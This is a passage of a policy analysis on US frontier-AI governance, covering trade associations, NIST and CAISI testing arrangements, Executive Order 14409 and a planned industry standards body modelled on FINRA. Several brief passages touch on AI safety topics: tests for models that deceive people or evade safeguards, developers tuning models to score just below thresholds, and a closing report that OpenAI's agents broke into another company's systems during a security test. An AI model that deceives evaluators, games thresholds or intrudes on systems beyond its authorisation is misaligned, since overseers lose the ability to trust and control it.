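All four founders of the FMF have belonged to ITI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also had ties to TechNet. These companies have therefore funded both an association that says it does not lobby and others that oppose particular rules. They had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models endanger public safety to join the FMF, while TechNet, which they were also supporting, warned CAISI against "premature" requirements for agents.

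A company can honestly believe both that the dangers are real and that voluntary practices handle them better than early legislation would. ITI opposed three specific export bills and supported a stronger CAISI, so not all of these associations oppose regulation in general.

The usual defence of such memberships is that companies join for many reasons and do not agree with every position an association takes. ITI's work supports this, since Flynn testified in favour of more than a dozen bills, on subjects including the electricity grid, critical minerals and the effects of AI on jobs. A developer might join because it needs power for its data centres and have no strong opinion on chip tracking.

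Trade associations can also help members in disputes with the government. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, technology groups urged President Trump to reconsider (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label*, 2026). On 16 March, TechNet, CCIA, ITI and a software industry association filed a joint brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which TechNet (2026) described as coming from "the entire technology sector". Anthropic left ITI less than six months later.

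A company's direct political spending is better evidence of its priorities than the associations it belongs to. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is more than 90 times what the average ITI member pays in dues. Judging Anthropic's view of regulation mainly by its membership of TechNet would therefore be misleading.

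Few companies disagree with their trade association this publicly. A member that privately opposes a position, but neither says so nor leaves, still helps pay for the lobbying and is still counted among the companies the association claims to represent. After Anthropic left, ITI's spokesperson said that its membership was "aligned" against the three export bills. A congressional committee weighing such a statement could ask which members had objected before the association took its position.

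## How NIST and CAISI work with companies and associations

NIST and CAISI can find out what AI companies think without an association. They invite hundreds of organisations into a joint research group, and they also sign agreements with individual developers to test their models before the public can use them.

### From a safety consortium to an AI consortium

On 2 November 2023 NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) seeking members for a consortium to work with the new US AI Safety Institute. The consortium launched in February 2024, and more than 280 organisations joined. The founding members listed by NIST (2024) included the tractor maker Deere, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, Duke University, the Free Software Foundation and the FMF. In the week of the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, spoke in favour of voluntary industry standards at an event hosted by ITI,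 according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* (2024).

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the institute into CAISI. The centre would still test models, but it would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These two jobs conflict, because if CAISI published evidence that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could use it to justify the rules CAISI is supposed to oppose.

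On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and one of its aims is to promote the use of American AI. In July, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed.

The consortium has also shrunk. The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 names, roughly a third fewer than before. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, so some of those that left may have objected to the new direction, and others may just not have returned the paperwork. The Free Software Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the research institute Data & Society are no longer members. Several other public-interest groups remain, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National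 Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum.

The trade and industry associations on the list include the FMF, ITI, BSA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Software & Information Industry Association, MLCommons and LF AI & Data, another part of the Linux Foundation. TechNet, CCIA, ACT and the US Chamber of Commerce are not on it. Google is itself a member and also belongs to at least three member associations (the FMF, ITI and MLCommons).

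### What members sign

Each member of NIST's AI Consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. According to the *AI Consortium FAQs*, members must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. The FAQs mention no membership fee. Individuals cannot join, but foreign organisations are welcome. NIST screens every applicant.

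The agreement must name everyone who works on the consortium's projects, even those who only help informally. NIST therefore knows which of a company's employees contributed to a document, although the public list names only the organisations. Readers of an FMF paper usually don't know which employees contributed to it.

Members may describe their role publicly only in prescribed wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. They must also send NIST drafts of any outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. The first rule usefully stops a company from advertising its membership as proof that its chatbot is safe. But together the rules could discourage a small member from complaining publicly that a draft document favours the largest developers, and such complaints are one of the few ways outsiders learn about disputes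 inside a committee.

NIST accepts qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. It does not describe a limit on how many members can come from one interest, such as the one-third limit the National Fire Protection Association used on its expert panels.

Six task groups do the work. One drafts a standard for testing AI systems, another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a third designs templates for documenting data and models. A fourth supports a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts, a fifth studies the weaknesses of language models for intelligence analysts, and a sixth shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks. The FMF and MLCommons work on overlapping subjects, but a public agency chooses the questions for these groups.

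### Testing agreements with individual developers

CAISI has agreements with individual companies for discussing unreleased models, since a consortium of 190 organisations is poorly suited to that. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

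| Developer | FMF | NIST consortium | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Member | Member | Not named in these announcements |
| Anthropic | Member | Member | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google | Member | Member | May 2026 |
| Meta | Member | Member | Not named in these announcements |
| Microsoft | Member | Member | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Member | Member | August 2024, since renegotiated |
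| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Not a member | Member | May 2026 |

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains how the tests work. A developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI can also examine a model after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements.

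This access makes CAISI less dependent on what companies say about their own products. If a company claims that its new model cannot help with a cyberattack, CAISI can test the claim and compare the results with those of a competitor's model.

However, the agreements are voluntary. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could share less next time, so CAISI has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. An association funded by members' dues has the same incentive with its members. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers, so it can criticise them without risking its access to the next one.

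### What an association can add

CAISI has direct access to five leading developers, so it needs the FMF less as a source of technical knowledge. It has probably seen a wider range of unreleased models than any single FMF member, and it has an agreement with xAI, which is not in the FMF. But a test lasting a few weeks won't show how a safeguard held up against millions of real users, or which near misses worried a company's engineers. CAISI could ask each developer about this separately, whereas FMF members can compare their experiences first and may find a pattern that none of them would have noticed alone.

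An association can also give officials a common position. If six companies have already argued over the definition of a dangerous capability, CAISI can respond to one document instead of six. That saves a small agency time, but it hides the disagreements that officials would have found most informative. If five of the companies could meet a stricter threshold and one could not, their joint paper might recommend the weaker threshold without mentioning that most of them could meet the stricter one. CAISI could find this out by asking the companies individually, so its direct contacts are a useful check on what associations tell it.

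The FMF's hardest role to replace is giving competitors a place to talk to each other. CAISI's agreement with Google does not let Google exchange jailbreaks with OpenAI, and neither company would want to describe a newly found vulnerability to 190 consortium members. CAISI could presumably host smaller meetings between developers, but companies might say less with an official present.

Some companies may also value an association's distance from government. The centre has had three names since early 2025 and has lost two directors since April 2026, while the FMF has kept the same name since 2023. An engineer deciding whom to call about a new kind of attack may well prefer the more stable organisation. The public has less reason to value this distance, because it can delay warnings to agencies.

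### First drafts of other people's standards

OMB tells agencies in its circular to prefer standards from private bodies, so NIST does not normally write the final version of a standard. It can still write a "zero draft", which it defines as a preliminary draft that is as thorough as possible and that stakeholders help to develop. NIST then gives the draft to the private standards system.

The main example is the standard for testing and evaluating AI. NIST published an outline in 2025 and invited comments, and the FMF responded that September. A consortium task group is now responsible for the draft, which is meant to help people judge whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A private standards body can then revise the text and put it through its own consensus process.

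This process gives a company at least three chances to influence the same text. It can comment on the outline, work on the draft in the task group, and then join the standards body's committee. A company that belongs to several associations can have them repeat its points at each stage. A small non-profit may be able to afford only one stage, and would have to guess which matters most.

The first draft may well matter most, because committees usually find it easier to amend a text than to replace it. The task group does not have to meet the circular's requirements for balance and appeals, which apply only once a standards body takes over. But a public agency is in charge of the first draft, which is better than having a standards body start from a paper that six companies wrote for themselves.

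It is too early to say how the comments affected the testing standard. At the end of July 2026, NIST still described the draft as future work, so there was no later text to compare with the outline.

The results of the work on AI agents are also hard to trace. In its January 2026 consultation, CAISI asked general questions instead of proposing a text, so there was no draft for the comments to change.

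NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating the uplift that AI systems give people. FMF members have expertise in this subject but also a commercial interest, because the way an agency measures uplift can affect whether a model appears dangerous. If NIST publishes the comments along with the final guide, anyone can check which requests it accepted and whether they came only from developers.

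### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article calls CAISI "tiny" and says staff have left. ITI takes in more than twice as much as CAISI.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. This makes it harder for CAISI to turn down help from industry. If an official has to finish guidance on a new kind of attack and the only colleague who understood the subject has just left, an FMF paper is an obvious place to start.

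OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ITI has made a similar request, and AI companies have not publicly tried to keep the center weak. Their support may be partly self-interested, since one competent federal tester would be easier to deal with than several states with their own rules. But a larger budget would also make CAISI less reliant on the companies' advice, which gives critics of the industry good reason to support the increase.

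NIST is also building its own tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. An agency that writes its own hidden test and pays for it with public money avoids the conflict of interest at MLCommons, which has taken money and design help from companies it tests.

Public funding does not protect CAISI from political pressure. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

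Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. A better-funded laboratory would produce more findings, but the public would benefit only if it could read them. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. (The centre has not stopped publishing altogether, as the draft on uplift shows.)

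The move could also affect what associations must disclose. Technical talks with CAISI scientists usually don't count as lobbying. But Kratsios and Cairncross run offices within the Executive Office of the President, so an association that tried to influence their decisions on the same draft would have to report what it spent.

By then CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists both testing American models and opposing burdensome foreign regulation among the center's tasks.

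### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It creates a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that belongs to the NIST consortium, describes the process in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

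National security agencies first develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. If a model reaches a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does, which gives them time to find and fix weaknesses that attackers could use the model to exploit.

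By early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. An earlier draft of the June order had given the government much longer to review a model.

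Stan describes these as talks with companies, not associations. That makes sense, because a delay of a few weeks can hurt one developer far more than another, and none would want a competitor to negotiate its launch date. Antitrust law is another reason for developers to deal with the government separately, since competitors cannot safely agree on release dates among themselves.

Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear whether the process was really voluntary. A developer deciding whether to decline a test would have had June's export controls on Anthropic in mind.

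The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date for companies (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests are meant to assess how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished more than five weeks later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month Trump also asked leading companies to police themselves under a separate voluntary pact.

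The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might help attackers. But the government could publish the steps of the review, the deadlines and a way to challenge a decision without revealing the questions. In this respect the FMF has been more open than the White House. Anyone can read its jailbreak scale and comment on it, while a small developer cannot tell whether the official threshold is reasonable or whether the companies in the July talks helped to set it.

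### Assessors that developers do not pay

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Developers do much the same when they write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them. The NSA does not earn money from releasing a model, so it has less motive than developers to be lenient, but it can still choose a bad test.

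It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate some of them to assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier AI. The candidates include centres run by MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

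These centres have secure buildings and staff who already know the subject. Their contracts restrict outside work, so, unlike some small evaluation firms, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. At least in cybersecurity, their experience also weakens the argument that only industry has enough expertise.

The centres are less independent of the government. The four candidates already have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a laboratory might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. The arrangement would therefore do more to prevent favours to developers than mistakes by the NSA. Publishing an unclassified summary of each assessment would help prevent both. An extra assessor also takes time and money, and the government has at most 30 days with each model. It would make sense for the centres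 to check the tests in advance so that they don't have to start from scratch with each new model.

The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. NIST would first consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure. The order does not include public criteria, so an electricity company that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right contacts. Early access could also give a company an advantage over competitors that have to wait. NIST could draft the criteria with its consortium, but several members would probably want to become partners themselves. It should also ask for comments from outside the consortium, particularly from the small utilities and hospitals that are least likely to have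 representatives in Washington.

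## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

CAISI has a small budget and can test unreleased models only with their developers' permission. Three of the developers it tests, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No government agency would supervise it. By early December 2026 no charter, chief executive, legal form or launch date had become public, so public knowledge of SAFA comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources.

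### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls proposing an AI version in April. Google proposed the same idea in a June policy paper, calling it "FARO".

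On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It asked the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body would maintain a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether its weights were open or closed and whichever country it came from. The developer would give the body access to the model up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the model's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

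Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough.

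The leading developers would help design the early tests, and the authority would later write its own and keep them secret. This order is understandable because only the developers know enough to start from scratch. But it means they would have shaped the tests whose success decides when the process becomes compulsory.

Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the plan. The White House was already considering a similar one. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted that they could not stay out of the matter entirely. They had already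 improvised restrictions twice that summer, first on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The plan stalled after reaching a draft executive order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men may have doubted the danger, as Huang said he did, but they also had business reasons to object. Meta competes with the companies behind the idea, and Nvidia sells chips to developers, who would need fewer of them during a slowdown.

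The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already in talks, to agree on standards within the industry before the government involved itself further. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei's 12 September essay on slowing down. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

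### What SAFA would do

SAFA would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and support outside experts who test models before release. It would also specify what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises.

This last task could be the most useful. ARI, an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety pledges within two years, with no outside standard to stop them. A company that promises to test a model "thoroughly" can decide afterwards what "thoroughly" means. A standard could specify which tests to run, how long before release to run them and who sees the results. The company could still break its promise, but outsiders would be able to tell.

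The rules on incidents deserve more suspicion. The founders would decide which of their own accidents they have to report, and all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has already argued for defining incidents narrowly.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add further tests. Their doubt is reasonable, since CAISI's director had resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

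Extra tests by SAFA would help if CAISI could see the results. But a company that expected a harsh assessment from CAISI could point to its SAFA results instead and offer CAISI less time with the model. SAFA could prevent this by requiring its members to let CAISI test the same models.

The group had not settled who could join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan's enforcement powers are also unclear.

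The candidates under discussion come from the small group of people who move between government, model evaluation and the AI companies. For the senior posts, the group planning the authority had considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The Information's sources cautioned that some people on the list had not yet been approached and that some might no longer be under consideration.

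Christiano already has ties to both a founder of SAFA and the agency whose work SAFA might share. If METR applied to become an accredited auditor, Barnes would be advising SAFA while it decided whether to approve METR. Before appointing anyone, SAFA would need rules about which advisers step aside from which decisions. These connections are not evidence of bad judgement, and SAFA would struggle to find qualified advisers who had none.

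SAFA's tax status is also an open question. It could become a 501(c)(6) association, like FINRA, or take another form. To qualify for 501(c)(6) status with only three member companies, it would have to show that it served a whole line of business, which would be harder if it kept competitors out.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to FINRA. An expelled firm therefore loses most of its business, and this gives FINRA its power.

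Suppose FINRA wants to restrict how brokers sell a risky product. Its board approves a draft rule and sends it to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, though it rarely does. Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that doesn't. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes the SEC as the "public backstop" in this arrangement.

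FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can have no material business relationship with a member firm. This rule is much stricter than the definition of independence on the Frontier Model Forum's tax return, under which a member company's policy chief counted as independent.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which argues for an AI version of FINRA, notes that brokerage firms, not taxpayers, fund FINRA. Because FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, it can displease any one of them without much risk to its funding. It also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to punish firms for the money, but its policies limit how it can spend fine money.

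| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokerage firms, by law | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of US deployment | Undecided; no law compels anyone |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, without naming an agency | None |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unknown |
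| Money | Fees from member firms | Mostly from industry | Unknown |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Unclear |

The difference in the number of members would matter even if SAFA copied everything else. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A staff of 100 would therefore cost $100 million before SAFA bought any computing power, or $33 million for each founder if they shared the bill equally. If one founder left, SAFA would lose a third of its income, twice the share that the Frontier Model Forum would lose with one of its six members. (At the same rate of pay, CAISI's entire budget would cover ten engineers.)

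Thomas wants to avoid this dependence with a compulsory charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum. No developer could then reduce the budget by leaving, and smaller and foreign companies that use American data centres would contribute too.

Thomas also recommends that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers should elect the industry governors jointly instead of each appointing one (as Frontier Model Forum members do), because an elected governor is less likely to push for rules that favour a single firm. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, so that neither group could pack the board. This approval rule needs a larger membership to be fair, because with only three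 industry governors, any two companies could veto a critic they disliked.

### What SAFA loses without a supervisor

Government supervision gives FINRA legal protection as well as authority. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that federal supervision protected FINRA's predecessor, a brokers' association, from an antitrust suit over restrictions on mutual fund sales. SAFA would not have this defence. If its founders used their votes to keep a rival's model off the market, a court could treat them much as the Supreme Court treated the steel companies in *Allied Tube*. The slowdown that Hassabis wanted the body to coordinate would be legally riskier, since competitors would be agreeing to limit their output without government approval.

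SAFA would avoid the kind of constitutional dispute that FINRA faces, because a purely voluntary body exercises no government power. This also means it cannot force anyone to comply. Courts have long limited how much government power Congress can give private organisations. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), published by the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The courts have not agreed, but in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA, for the duration of a lawsuit, from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

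There is also a political argument for keeping some distance from the government. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. In this design, the self-regulator would be independent because the president could not remove its board members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, similarly prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The administration's plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House makes this concern serious. But it supports a board that neither the president nor the companies could easily control, because removing the government and leaving the companies in charge would not protect the board from company influence.

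A supervised AI body with binding rules would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust suits. The new body would send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. SAFA could fit into this arrangement without much change. A government agency would then check its standards, and its members would have a commercial reason to comply.

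### Who should pay for the standard and the test?

The most detailed advice on conflicts of interest was published on 23 July, before SAFA had a name. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy responded to Hassabis's proposal and the Bessent plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three accept FINRA as a reasonable starting point but raise five unresolved questions, about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

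They compare the plan's independence with that of credit rating agencies. A company that sells a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay. If the agency is too strict, the company can take its next bond to a competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the public lost trust in the system.

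The comparison with rating agencies fits the auditors SAFA would accredit better than it fits the rest of the plan. A company dissatisfied with SAFA itself would have no competing standards body to turn to, although a founder could still threaten to leave. But if each developer chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors would be in almost the same position as the rating agencies, and one with a reputation for failing models might find few clients. SAFA could assign auditors to developers or make developers change auditors every few years. Otherwise, accreditation would show that an auditor was competent, but not that it could be strict without losing clients.

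FINRA tries to limit conflicts of interest by giving public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the interests of people in public seats can change. A retired official might join the board with no ties to the industry and later advise an investment fund that owns shares in companies in that industry.

Unlike FINRA's findings about brokers who overcharge customers, the authority's test results could be state secrets, for example if they showed that a model can hack into power stations. The authority would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If the intelligence agencies took too much control of it, it could become one of their branches without the usual safeguards, but if they had too little contact with it, a foreign government might learn of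 a model's dangerous ability before the United States did.

Governments in Europe and Asia have little reason to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public may also lose interest in tests for hacking and biological weapons if nobody examines AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

SAFA is better placed than most evaluators to get access to models. Developers now decide for each release what outsiders may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. SAFA's founders own three of the most important families of models, and could promise access in its charter. That promise would be even more useful if it covered models the companies use only internally, since unreleased models can also do damage. Finding people who can test such models well may be harder than getting access, because most of them already work for the companies.

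Nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of a frontier model reliably. Models soon score near the top of a benchmark, results have errors that testers do not report, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer updates the model. The article therefore recommends certifying a company's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single result. Such a certificate would stay valid longer, but a company can follow a careful process and still release a dangerous model. SAFA would also have to publish test results for its approval to mean much.

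The central recommendation is to divide the work among separate institutions with separate money.

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A body free of industry money | Neutral sources outside the industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering group such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not specified in detail, but any company funding would come with multi-year commitments and guaranteed access |

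RAND, a research organisation that has long done classified work, would contribute its knowledge of national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its experience with civil rights. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. The public would see general ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the government would keep the details of dangerous abilities classified.

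Nguyen and colleagues argue that "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process" of defining safety, and do not say who would fund it instead. Philanthropists are an obvious source, but several of the wealthiest donors in this field, including two backers of the AI Safety Fund, have invested in AI companies. Public money would raise fewer conflicts of interest, and the work need not cost much, because writing a definition takes experts' time and little computing power. The money could even come from a government abroad. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards.

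The tools are harder to separate from the definitions than they appear in the table. If MLCommons' engineers made the AI judges in its safety benchmark slightly more lenient, more models would get good grades without anyone changing the definition of safety. The public-interest evaluators would therefore need to be able to inspect and adjust the tools that industry paid for.

Even so, the division would be a large improvement on the reported plan for SAFA, which would put definitions, incident rules, auditors' credentials and perhaps testing in a body that three developers founded. The easiest first step would be to move the definitions out of SAFA. Developers that help pay for a test have some influence over how well it works, but helping to define a pass would give them more, because a lenient definition can make even an excellent test ineffective.

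On a Lawfare podcast about the article, Nguyen repeated that decisions needed more voices from outside both the companies and the government. The article proposes that a small coalition of outside groups draft a blueprint with the companies and officials. The working group that The Information described in September was meeting before any such blueprint existed.

### The charge of a cartel

On 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

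A standard could hurt Cohere even though, unlike a typical cartel, it neither fixes prices nor divides customers. If SAFA sets its threshold above the level of Cohere's models, they would be exempt from testing. But a bank buying AI might still ask every supplier for a SAFA-approved audit because the best-known suppliers have one. Cohere would then have to pay for an audit against a standard its competitors wrote, or lose the sale. Hassabis expects the label of frontier developer to carry "significant prestige", which would put companies without it at a similar disadvantage.

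If the threshold were lower, Cohere would have to participate fully. Thomas warns that established companies have an interest in setting the threshold to their own advantage, so he would let the government supervisor set it. SAFA has no such supervisor. His proposal would initially cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ basic calculations, a level only a handful of models have reached, and later switch to a test of capability.

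Government supervision would not fully answer Gomez's objection either, because in Thomas's version foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or sit on the board. The reasons for excluding them mainly concern China and security clearances, and are weaker for a company from an allied country such as Canada. Reserving a few seats for allies, as the Council on Foreign Relations article suggests, would be fairer.

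Developers of open-weight models have a more technical worry. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and repair flaws quickly. A developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies that other people run. If SAFA's founders wrote their own methods into the standard, for instance by requiring developers to fix a critical flaw within days of release, an open-weight developer could fail however carefully it had tested the model. The risk may also be higher when nobody can withdraw a model, so a fair standard might still be stricter for open weights. Open-weight developers need to take part in writing the standard so that they can argue about which requirements reflect danger and which only reflect how the founders do business. Hassabis offered them seats on the board in July. The September plan would apparently leave them out of the first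 evaluations, and might later bind them to rules they did not help write.

The companies' best reply is that they asked for federal oversight first, but the draft order stalled and the White House told them to agree among themselves. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, and OpenAI's agents had meanwhile broken into another company's systems during a security test. It would be odd to criticise the companies for writing common standards if they would also be criticised for having none.

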